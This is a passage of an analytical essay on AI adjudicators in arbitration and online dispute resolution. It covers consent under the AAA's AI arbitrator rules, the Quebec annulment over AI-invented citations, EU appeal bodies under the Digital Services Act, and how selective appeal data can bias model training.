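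Trademark owners still win the great majority of cases, but so many of the registrations are blatantly abusive that a high win rate alone doesn't show bias. In *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (2016), the legal scholar Daniel Klerman still saw the complainant's choice of provider as a reason for providers to favour complainants. The incentive is clear, but nobody assigned complaints to providers at random, so the evidence that it changed decisions is much weaker than the evidence from FINRA's lists.

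### When one model decides every case

If a single model decides every case, the parties have no list of arbitrators to strike names from, and no arbitrator has to worry about her next fee. But in a hybrid system where the parties choose the human who reviews the model's drafts, a company could still strike reviewers who often change drafts in the consumer's favour.

The choice of provider would matter more. Egan and colleagues argue that their results apply wherever parties can influence who decides and the decision-makers want to be chosen. Large companies usually write the arbitration clause, as in the 582 clauses that Horton (2025) collected from America's biggest companies. They can name a provider in it, so a company unhappy with an AI adjudicator could move all its future cases to another provider.

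A provider could make the model favour corporate clients without telling it to, by trying two versions and keeping the one those clients complain about less. This is an inference from how human arbitrators and providers behave, and no study has yet tested it on AI adjudicators. Research on human arbitration offers little help because, as Talesh and Alter observe, scholars have rarely compared arbitration systems. An exception is Chandrasekher and Horton's study of more than 40,000 cases at four providers, which Graham (2018) describes in *Arbitration Nation*.

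A company could also learn what influences the model's decisions. Horton and Chandrasekher's consumer data included 1,279 arbitrators, so knowing one arbitrator's preferences was of limited use. If a single model decided every case, the same knowledge would apply to all of them.

The jacket seller could file half of its defences with the listing first and half with the photographs first. It would need about 1,600 cases of each kind to reliably detect whether the order raises its win rate from 50 to 55 percent. A very large seller might have that many, but the buyer has only one. If the seller can get access to the model or a similar one, it can run the experiment on invented disputes without waiting for real ones.

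No direct evidence yet shows how much this would help. The test on 4,570 awards gives some reason for doubt, since experience in the forum seemed to matter less than the company itself. But no company could put thousands of trial filings before a human arbitrator, so that result may not carry over.

A provider could measure the danger by rewording the same dispute in many ways and counting how often the model's decision changes. It could also let both sides try out their filings, or collect the facts through fixed forms, as eBay did for buyers' complaints. Sellers would have to use the forms too, although eBay let them write freely.

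Some companies' other advantages would probably survive the change. A company with complete delivery records and a well-drafted contract will give the model a better file, which could matter a great deal if the model decides on documents alone. In Horton and Chandrasekher's employment data, employees lost all 92 cases that arbitrators decided on documents alone. However, employees with weak claims may have been more likely to skip a hearing, and consumers suffered no significant disadvantage in such cases.

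Striking could keep affecting awards even after it ended, if a developer trained a model to imitate FINRA's past awards. Investors in those cases got 53 percent of their claims on average, but Egan and colleagues estimate that the arbitrators themselves would have thought 61 percent fair. The developer could correct part of this gap by giving more weight to awards from arbitrators whom firms usually struck, provided those arbitrators had heard some cases. That would raise the average to about 57.5 percent. The remaining 3.5 points are harder to recover, because every arbitrator in the archive was competing for work when she made her awards.

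## What did the parties agree to, and could they refuse?

When a company names an arbitration provider in its standard contract, customers accept that provider by accepting the contract. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss a proposed class action by consumers who accuse it of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA argued that the consumers were trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*. That may be a good defence, but the consumers could reply that they did not choose the AAA.

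### Four separate agreements

Suppose the jacket marketplace's terms send every dispute to a provider that uses an AI system and trains it on past cases. By clicking "Buy", the customer may be agreeing to four things:

- to give up her right to go to court
- to let this particular provider decide
- to let an AI system shape the decision
- to let the provider train the system on her case

A party could reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. One builder might be glad to stay out of court and trust the AAA, but want a human to be the first to weigh the evidence. Another might not mind the AI but object to having its prices in the training data. Training also affects how the system decides other people's cases after the dispute ends, and the provider can't easily remove one case from a trained model.

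### What people think they signed

American law keeps people out of court on the ground that they agreed to arbitrate. To test how much people know about what they agree to, Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *“Whimsy Little Contracts” with Unexpected Consequences*, showed 668 American adults a typical credit card contract with an arbitration clause. The contract also barred class actions, in which many customers sue together, and stated this twice in bold. Only 43 percent noticed the arbitration clause, and 61 percent of those thought they could still take a large dispute to court. Of the 303 people who said they had never accepted such a clause, 264 had at least one account that came with one.

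Part of the money for the survey came from an endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers have an interest in keeping disputes in court, so it was worth repeating the survey. *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?* (Sommers, 2024) did so with just over a thousand adults and a real 28-page bank account agreement. The median respondent looked at the agreement for 33 seconds. When respondents were asked to list up to five things they remembered, 27 mentioned arbitration and 122 mentioned an annual fee that wasn't in the contract.

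Sommers then asked respondents to imagine that a data breach at the bank had cost them thousands of dollars and that the bank refused to pay. For the last two questions below, she told them that the contract made the arbitrator's decision final and that the arbitrator had made a mistake about the law.

| Could the customer... | Wrongly said yes | Correctly said no |
|---|---|---|
| have a court decide, against the bank's wishes? | 56% | 16% |
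| have a jury? | 48% | 22% |
| join a class action? | 60% | 14% |
| appeal to another arbitrator? | 62% | 7% |
| start again in court? | 35% | 21% |

The rest were unsure. Only 5 of 946 people answered all five questions correctly, and random guessing would have produced about four. On each question, the share of correct answers was well below the one third expected from guessing. Many respondents therefore wrongly believed that they could still go to court whatever they signed.

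People may read a contract in a survey less carefully than one that will bind them, although studies of real customers also find that very few read the terms. A better objection is that some contracts let customers opt out of arbitration, which some American courts have treated as a sign of real choice. But Sommers cites a 2015 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in which 27 percent of credit card arbitration agreements allowed customers to opt out, yet only 0.3 percent of consumers thought they had been offered the chance, and none had taken it. In Sommers's own survey, 18 percent realised that the bank let new customers opt out. If a company added a line about AI to such a clause, there is little reason to think its customers would notice.

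### Who can refuse, and when?

| Arrangement | The side that complains | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao's jury | Chose between the jury and customer service | Had to accept the buyer's choice or give up its shop |
| Polymarket | Accepts the token vote by betting | Accepts the token vote by betting |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Agrees when filing | Can refuse within ten business days |
| Argentina's customer ombudsman | Can reject the ruling after reading it | Joins voluntarily, and is then bound if the consumer accepts |

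Refusing is easiest on Polymarket, because nobody needs to bet, but what its users have agreed to is less clear. Someone who bet in May on the Strategy bitcoin market accepted the question as it was worded then and could not have read the clarification Polymarket published on 1 June.

Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and agrees to use the AI arbitrator. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if the parties' contract provides for it. Once both have agreed, neither can withdraw alone, although the AAA can remove a case it considers unsuitable.

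When both parties choose this route, they "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human then reviews and can rewrite. AAA-ICDR says on its website that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions can be true, since a human signs every award. But the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell how much it shaped the decision, or whether the human rewrote it or approved it unread.

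The AI, not the parties, picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The AAA replaces that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias, and the rules don't mention any test of whether the objection is justified. A company that keeps private rankings of arbitrators, as brokerage firms reportedly do, might be able to use objections to remove those it ranks poorly.

Both sides can also agree to the AI arbitrator before any dispute exists, as Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) points out. A company could therefore write it into a standard contract, and the other party would opt in just by accepting the fine print. The current rules and sign-up page offer both sides a way back to ordinary arbitration, but it is unclear whether this would help someone whose contract already names the AI arbitrator. Each case follows the rules in force when it is filed, so a person who signs such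 a contract today is accepting rules that the AAA may not have written yet.

For now, the tool takes only two-party commercial and construction cases decided on documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA expects it to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. Standard contracts would matter much more in those disputes.

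### Argentina lets the consumer read the ruling first

Under Argentina's *Disposición 893/2025* (Ministerio de Economía, 2025), a company can volunteer to have a customer ombudsman (*Defensor del Cliente*) deal with its customers' complaints. The ombudsman can be one person or a panel with an odd number of members. The company nominates the person or panel members, who may be its own employees, but the national consumer authority must approve them. A lawyer with a record in consumer protection must hold the post or sit on the panel.

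If the two sides don't settle, the ombudsman issues an opinion. If the consumer accepts it, the company must comply and the dispute is over. If she rejects it, she can still go to the authorities or to court. So the jacket buyer would only need to decide whether the opinion was good enough, without having to predict whether the forum would be fair or understand a clause about it.

This also reduces the harm from letting the company pick the people who judge it. An ombudsman who always found for the company would only send dissatisfied customers elsewhere. But the protection is incomplete, because a tired customer may accept a poor offer to avoid months of waiting.

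Kleros, the blockchain jury project, has written that this measure (which it calls Resolution 893/2025) gives it legal force comparable to court decisions. The official text doesn't go that far. It makes an accepted opinion binding on the company, and it doesn't mention Kleros. It requires the authority to approve the people who decide, which would be hard to reconcile with anonymous jurors. The text has no provision on AI, but it describes ombudsmen as natural persons. An AI system presumably couldn't hold the post, although it might draft the opinions.

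A companion measure from the same month, 892/2025, reformed Argentina's state-run consumer arbitration, in which rulings bind both sides. Baker McKenzie's *Argentina* (2025) describes the new system as including an AI tool for managing disputes and analysing cases. ADEBA's *Otras Normas 16/2025* (2025), a bulletin from an Argentine banking association, mentions only the possibility of adding an AI system. Whether AI is part of the system matters because a consumer can't reject a ruling just because she dislikes it.

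### When nobody asked

Parties can't agree to the use of AI if nobody tells them about it. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in a dispute between an association of care homes and the public health agency Santé Québec. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose, as Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* explains. They had chosen a person to decide, and the arbitrator had handed over too much of that job to AI. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

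Most uses of AI leave weaker evidence than invented citations, which are easy to check. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration over computer games asked an American court to overturn the award, alleging that the arbitrator had let AI decide the case. In a filing partly reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), his lawyers pointed to facts in the award that nobody had put in evidence. They also said that a law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human had written one paragraph. ChatGPT answered no, but that is poor evidence. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

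In its guidance, the AAA now tells arbitrators to disclose the AI tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. Disclosure at least gives a party the chance to object before the award. If she objected afterwards, she would have to prove what the arbitrator did in private.

### Rules that don't depend on consent

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Explicit consent is one exception, but a company that relies on it must still let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

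Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a human signature on every award would seem to take a hybrid system outside it. But in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could itself count as such a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. It is an open question whether the same reasoning would cover an arbitrator who approves nearly every draft. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it could help the jacket buyer but not two construction companies.

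The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and the parties can't waive these duties by clicking a box. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

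The third law is the directive on consumer dispute resolution, which the EU revised in late 2025. Under the Commission's original proposal for the revision, a party could ask a human to review an outcome produced by automated means.

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for AI in courts on 3 June 2026. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, the draft keeps AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and makes the human decision-maker alone accountable. This suits courts, because a defendant usually can't choose her court, so asking for her consent would mean little. The draft doesn't cover arbitration. The blog's contributors think arbitrators shouldn't copy it wholesale, but they credit it with raising the question of where assistance ends and adjudication begins, which arbitration guidelines have answered only in general terms. A party who agrees to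 "AI assistance" also needs an answer to that question.

### One click for the forum and the training

Anyone who wants to use the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator must also accept that the AAA may use some data for training. *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025) sets out the terms for the platform the tool runs on. In it, the AAA promises not to use case information to train the underlying foundation models, but it may train its own private version on de-identified and aggregated operational data, "generalized insights" and the parties' voluntary feedback.

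The list beside the tick box is broader. Users of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) platform who tick the box agree that the AAA may improve its AI with the parties' submissions and the AI's output, as well as with de-identified data and feedback. It is therefore unclear whether the AAA could train its private version on the text of a party's claim. Users also accept the AI-led procedure with the same click, and the terms offer no way to accept the procedure and the data use separately.

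The firms whose construction awards were used to train the AI arbitrator had finished their cases before it existed. The American Arbitration Association says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the training protected confidentiality, but does not say whether it asked the firms for permission.

A separate tick box for consent to training would be easy to add, but its timing would matter. If parties could decide after the award, a repeat player could agree whenever it won and refuse whenever it lost. Galanter described a similar strategy, in which companies settle the cases likely to set a bad precedent, but here the company could avoid the bad example without paying for a settlement. The archive would collect the company's wins and leave out its losses, and the model would learn from that record. It would therefore be better to ask both sides before anyone knows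 the result and to use the case only if both agree. The people who agree may still have different disputes from those who don't, so the developer would have to watch for selective labels.

### Does opting in settle the matter?

Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) quotes Svetlana Gitman, an AAA official, as saying of the AI arbitrator that "no one can force you to do it". That assurance is strong in a dispute between two construction firms of similar size, because both have lawyers and can read the rules, and a firm that refuses gets the arbitration it would have had anyway.

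A small subcontractor is less free to refuse the AI arbitrator. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning a $6,000 claim, which makes the claim worth $3,600 on average. After the $2,500 filing cost, that leaves $1,100. The AAA puts the saving over ordinary arbitration at 35 to 45 percent. If this applied to the filing cost, the ordinary route would cost about $3,800 to $4,500. That is more than the claim is worth, so refusing the AI arbitrator would in practice mean dropping the claim. An arbitrator can order the loser to pay the costs, which would improve the sums for a strong claim.

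The savings are still uncertain. The AAA published similar percentages in October 2025 based on early testing, and according to Quinn Emanuel, the tool had not produced an award by March 2026.

Requiring both sides to agree protects a party who fears the forum, but it can also hurt the weaker party by letting the other side refuse just to avoid paying. If the main contractor owes the $6,000, it can refuse the AI arbitrator and leave the subcontractor with a procedure it can't afford. The EU's platform for consumer disputes gave traders much the same veto, and few of them ever answered a complaint. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI arbitrator had decided no cases in its first few months partly because both sides must agree to use it.

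Defenders of cheap private forums can therefore reply that critics compare these forums with court cases that would never happen. This is largely right for the jacket buyer. Nobody hires a lawyer over $80, and even British Columbia's online tribunal, which exists for small disputes, spends about $2,100 on each case it closes. If an AI adjudicator could decide her case reasonably well for a dollar, she would be better off with it than with a right to sue that she will never use. How consumers with larger claims would do in court is less clear. Ware, in the Harvard Negotiation Law Review, could point to only one study comparing consumer arbitration with litigation.

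But the reply supports offering the cheap forum more than it supports making its decisions final. If hardly anyone would sue over $80, a company loses little by letting customers reject the ruling and go to court, as Argentina does. The right to go to court would matter mainly in large claims and in class actions, where thousands of buyers of the same fake wool jacket could sue together. Those are presumably the cases that companies most want to keep out of court and in which customers give up the most by clicking to accept the terms.

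## What does a right of appeal achieve, and who uses it?

If an AI adjudicator rejects the jacket buyer's claim because it overlooked her photo of the label, an appeal could get her $80 back. Appeals could also help people who never file one. A reviewer who sees many similar disputes can make sure that buyers with the same evidence get the same result. A provider may take more care over its decisions if it expects someone to check them. Developers can also use successful appeals to find where the adjudicator goes wrong.

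These purposes can conflict. If the model has made the same mistake in a thousand cases and only this buyer appeals, correcting her case alone means that like cases are treated less consistently. The model will also repeat the mistake until somebody changes it, whereas a judge who has been overturned may remember that in later cases.

### Courts that check the procedure but not the answer

A court that reviews an arbitration award usually can't correct an ordinary mistake about the law. Some American courts have made an exception for arbitrators who knew the law and deliberately ignored it. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to settle whether that exception is valid, according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm. Complaints about the hearing often fail too. In a case reported in California Courts Newsroom's *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn’t Invalidate Arbitrators’ Award*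 (2026), a federal appeals court let an award stand even though the arbitrators had not made sure that the hearing was recorded and had allegedly kept interrupting the plaintiff.

The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the case about invented citations, shows how this kind of review works. Osman, a company that runs a care home, claimed that a public health body owed it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for beds it had kept available from 2019 to 2022. The health body refused to pay in 2021. Under an agreement that covered both sides, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. ARIHQ gave notice nearly three years later. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late.

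Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, because Quebec law doesn't let a contract change the time limits for suing. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that even a mistake about a mandatory law is no reason to annul an award. He added that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction case. He also heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, but this didn't change his decision. This kind of review therefore does nothing to make arbitrators decide similar cases the same way.

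Their second argument was about the citations. Jeanniot had relied on a legal scholar's article that nobody could find, and on three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. His own legal reasoning cited no other authorities, since the rest appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments. Santé Québec, the public health agency, objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan thought the citations were evidence enough, and concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

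Sheehan gave several reasons why this mattered. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to his decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret. And people who have to write out their reasons sometimes discover that their first impression was wrong, so Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had checked the cases. Sheehan therefore annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

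According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot gave a trade journal a different account. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and trusted the result. If so, "delegated" is a strong word for what he did. But the point about reasons still applies, because someone who looks for real cases may find one that goes against him. In this dispute, he might instead have found the construction case, which supported him. The new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again, this time with real citations. Eight months after the award, the parties had won a proper procedure, but their dispute was still unresolved.

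The judgment leaves a good deal of room for AI. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable tool, and mentioned that lawyers already use AI for research, summaries, transcription and improving wording. An award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue. Sheehan also left open whether a court hearing a full appeal might uphold a correct decision despite the faulty procedure.

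Courts elsewhere may follow him. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec rule closely matches one in the New York Convention, although most courts want to see a substantial defect or an effect on the outcome. However, the argument depends on the parties having chosen a human to decide. If they agree to let AI do it, Arbitration Matters sees very little room for annulment. So people who choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may be giving up the one argument that worked in Quebec. (This would be harder in France, where only a natural person can be an arbitrator.)

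No American court has yet ruled on the question. *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the computer games case, ended in December 2025 because it involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring this kind of dispute to federal court. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), which tracks news on the case, lists nothing after the dismissal. A consumer with a similar complaint about a small award would presumably have to try a state court.

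The case was an awkward test anyway because, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, Valve told the court that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had himself recently been sanctioned for AI-invented citations.

### Kleros's growing juries

Unlike these courts, Kleros, the blockchain jury project, lets parties appeal the decision on who was right. Each appeal goes to a new jury with twice as many members as the last one, plus one, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one. The parties have to pay the jurors' fees. If each juror cost $5, the first jury would cost $15, the first appeal $35 and the second $75, for a total of $125 in a dispute over an $80 jacket.

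The rising cost discourages hopeless appeals and makes it expensive to bribe the final jury. It also favours whichever side can better afford another round.

Appeals can influence the first jury even if nobody files one. Kleros pays jurors for matching the final ruling, so they have a reason to consider what a later, larger jury would decide. Lesaege and colleagues see this as a protection against collusion, because jurors can't easily make a deal with people Kleros hasn't drawn yet. But it doesn't protect the later jury from the first one's influence. Votes become public after each round, so appeal jurors can look up the first result, and because they are paid to agree with a majority, they may treat that result as a focal point.

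### Free appeals against social media platforms

Since 2024 the EU has run a much larger experiment under its Digital Services Act, which lets people challenge a platform's decision to delete a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform or go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). Users currently pay nothing, and the platform generally pays whether it wins or loses. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to obey the ruling.

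The system started slowly. In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has since grown quickly. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and its staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, so they know what the platform decided.

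The table combines figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), published in May, with figures from its next report, as cited in EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The two reporting periods overlap by six months.

| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | Over 24,000 | 43,000 |
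| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | Over 19,600 |
| Decisions in which staff saw the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those that went against the platform | 59% | 74% |

The last row covers only a minority of the 10,285 decisions made by March 2026, because 72 percent were defaults, in which the platform didn't send the content and the user won automatically. If defaults count as wins, users won 88 percent of the time, but in most of those cases nobody at the Appeals Centre had reviewed the platform's decision.

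Suspended accounts are the worst example. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions and saw the content in fewer than 150 of them. It sided with the user in only about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead.

Its Berlin counterpart, User Rights, has had similar trouble. In the cases where it needed to see restricted content, 66 percent of its decisions rested on missing information, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. (Two of the five authors work for User Rights.)

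Winning an appeal doesn't help much if the platform ignores the ruling. At User Rights, people who complained about TikTok eventually succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for Meta's platforms. Some succeeded before any ruling, because in about 36 percent of User Rights' completed cases the platform reversed its decision soon after hearing about the complaint. An appeal can therefore help just by making the platform review its decision.

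The figures of 59 and 74 percent cover only the disputes that people brought, and the mix of disputes changed, so the rise may not mean that platforms are getting worse. Over 1,000 of the newer cases were reports of scams, and 86 percent of those went against the platform. They can't explain most of the rise, because the rate without them would still be roughly 71 percent. The rest could reflect worse moderation, better-chosen complaints or a difference in which posts the platforms sent.

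### Does the threat of an appeal improve the first decision?

The best evidence that a right of appeal can make the original decisions more accurate comes from a laboratory experiment. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation, and gave some of them the option of an outside appeal. Sullivan and colleagues report that the players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when this option existed. However, appeal rulings in the game were binding, and the person complaining had to pay a real fee. The platform refunded that fee and paid the appeal body only if the complaint succeeded.

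The EU dropped the binding rulings, partly out of fear of privatising the courts. It still allowed a small fee, but users can choose among the bodies, so one that charges will lose users to one that doesn't. The Appeals Centre announced a fee of five euros but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about ten euros until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

This weakens the incentive that worked in the laboratory. Suppose a dispute costs €100. If the platform pays only when it loses, a challenged decision costs it €100 if the decision was wrong and nothing if it was right. If the platform always pays, both cost it €100. It can still save money by reducing the number of disputes, either by making better decisions or by making the appeal hard to find. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms still don't tell users clearly about their right to appeal.

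Sullivan and colleagues' argument about incentives is sound, even though they work with an industry partnership that runs a group of platforms on this subject, and platforms would like to pay less. But charging users even five euros would deter some people.

A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), says that platforms will pay for decisions that go against them. This again gives platforms a financial reason to decide correctly. But if users pay nothing, the body may earn money only when it rules for them. To avoid that incentive, someone would also have to pay it for the cases that users lose.

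The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers conducted, lists five problem areas: fees, which decisions users can appeal, the exchange of case information, telling users about the system, and whether platforms carry out the rulings. The Commission has also begun evaluating the whole DSA, and The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the evaluation will cover the appeal bodies.

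### A right to a human reviewer

The law sometimes guarantees that a person will look at a case first decided by a machine. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people this right for some fully automated decisions. The Digital Services Act similarly bars platforms from using software alone to decide the complaints they receive.

Article 22 may cover more systems than one would think. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that even choosing which posts appear in someone's feed might count as a "decision" if it could have serious consequences.

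These rights are cheap to use, but the reviewer normally works for the company that made the decision. Neither law requires the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the machine's decision.

| | Who pays | Who decides | Does the reviewer see the first decision? | Can the reviewer correct a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court review of an award | The applicant, or the loser if the court orders it | A judge | Yes | Rarely, but can annul the award |
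| Kleros appeal | The parties, and more in each round | A larger jury | Can look it up | Yes |
| Digital Services Act body | Usually the platform | The body's own reviewers | Yes | Yes, but the platform can ignore it |
| Human review of an automated decision | The company | Usually the company's staff | Usually | Yes |

Anchoring is possible in all four. How often people correct an AI draft they have seen is a separate question, and answering it requires the evidence on AI arbitrators.

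### Who appeals?

Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the law's first two years, and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission. Very few users then appeal to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports a total of more than 65,000 disputes at the Centre since November 2024, or about one for every 2,500 internal complaints. The periods differ and other bodies also hear disputes, but outside appeals would be rare even if the true number were ten times higher.

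Part of the reason is that people don't know about them. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), the centre's chief executive recalls that it received 128 disputes from individuals on the day it published its May report, a record for one day. Publicity evidently leads more people to appeal, so the record is little evidence that platforms made more mistakes that day.

Organisations are much more persistent. Three groups that campaign against hate speech and for diversity in the media brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases in which the centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up. Two of the groups are based in Belgium and Slovakia, both among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Here the repeat players are complainants, and they use appeals partly to build evidence about the platforms. This is a good use of the system, but it means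 the rulings cover hate speech in great detail and hardly deal with suspended accounts.

Appeals are also rare in British Columbia. In 2024/25, parties asked for court review about once for every 210 cases the online tribunal closed, although many of those cases had ended without a decision that anyone could challenge.

Nobody seems to have measured how often companies and consumers appeal the same kind of online ruling. A company with a lawyer and many similar cases has more reason to appeal than someone who has lost $80. The size of the difference in appeal rates matters a great deal to a developer who wants to train a model on the results.

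### Why corrections from appeals mislead a model

Suppose an AI adjudicator wrongly decides 50 cases against firms and 50 against consumers, so its errors favour neither side. Firms appeal often and get 60 percent of the errors against them corrected, while consumers get 5 percent corrected.

| | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against firms | 50 | 30 | 20 |
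| Against consumers | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

Every correction made on appeal was right, but the appeals have already done some harm, because the mistakes that remain hurt consumers more than twice as often as firms.

The corrections are selective labels because they cover only decisions that someone appealed, and training on them would worsen the disadvantage to consumers. The developer sees 30 cases in which the model was too hard on firms and 2.5 in which it was too hard on consumers, a ratio of 12 to 1, although the model makes both mistakes equally often. A model trained to avoid the corrected mistakes will probably start to favour firms. It will then make more mistakes against consumers, but consumers rarely appeal, so few of these mistakes may appear in the next set of corrections.

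The developer doesn't know the two rates, because it can't see the mistakes that people accepted. If it did, it could give each consumer correction twelve times as much weight, but two or three consumer cases would then have to stand in for 50. If chance produced only one, the estimate would be 20 mistakes, and if it produced four, the estimate would be 80. Those few consumers may also be unusual, with larger claims or a relative who is a lawyer. Weighting also can't correct for a type of mistake that nobody appeals.

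Real appeal data can be very lopsided, as the rulings of the Digital Services Act bodies show. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use these rulings to adjust their automated moderation. This is sensible when the rulings are well reasoned and somebody has reviewed the posts. But the Appeals Centre's rulings on suspended accounts are nearly all defaults, so a model trained on them would treat almost every suspension as wrong. Leaving out the defaults puts the share of wrong decisions at about one in three, which could be too low if the platforms mostly sent the posts they felt sure about.

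### Checking the cases that nobody appealed

The remedy is to have people decide a random sample of these cases again, without seeing the first result. Every case must have a known chance of selection, so that neither a party's persistence nor a platform's cooperation affects which cases the developer learns from.

A hypothetical forum makes 100,000 decisions, half against firms and half against consumers, and 5,000 in each half are wrong. For simplicity, this example assumes that nobody appeals a correct decision. Appeals correct 3,000 of the mistakes against firms and 250 of those against consumers. Of the decisions that nobody appealed, about 4.3 percent of those against firms are wrong, and 9.5 percent of those against consumers.

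If reviewers decide 400 cases of each kind afresh, they should find about 17 mistakes against firms and 38 against consumers. That is usually enough to show that the difference isn't due to chance. The developer can then scale these numbers up to the whole caseload and add the mistakes corrected on appeal to get back to around 5,000 mistakes on each side.

This is cheap for simple disputes. If each case takes half an hour and the reviewer earns $100 an hour, 800 cases cost $40,000, or 40 cents for each of the 100,000 decisions. The sample size depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be, so a forum with a million cases would need about the same number. But a forum that decides a few hundred construction disputes a year would have to redo nearly all of them, and at, say, $3,000 for a day's reading, 800 reviews would cost $2.4 million.

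Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get 5 percent of cases wrong, they will dispute about 9 percent of the decisions against firms and 14 percent of those against consumers. These figures would overstate the adjudicator's error rates and understate the difference between the two sides. A second reviewer could check only the disputed decisions, about 90 cases, for another $4,500.

The sample contains only 55 mistakes to learn from, but it also contains about 745 correct decisions, which appeals would rarely reveal. The developer could train the model on some of these cases and test it on the rest.

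The reviews may be the cheapest part, because they would show that about 4,750 consumers had wrongly lost and never appealed. At $80 each, that comes to $380,000, and the sample would identify only 38 of those consumers.

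## How are AI adjudicators built, and how well do they decide?

At the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a human arbitrator checks every award that the AI arbitrator drafts, whether or not anyone complains. The AI arbitrator went live in November 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA was the first major arbitration institution to use AI to generate awards. Bloomberg Government reports that JAMS, a competitor of the AAA, offers AI transcription.

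### From filing to signed award

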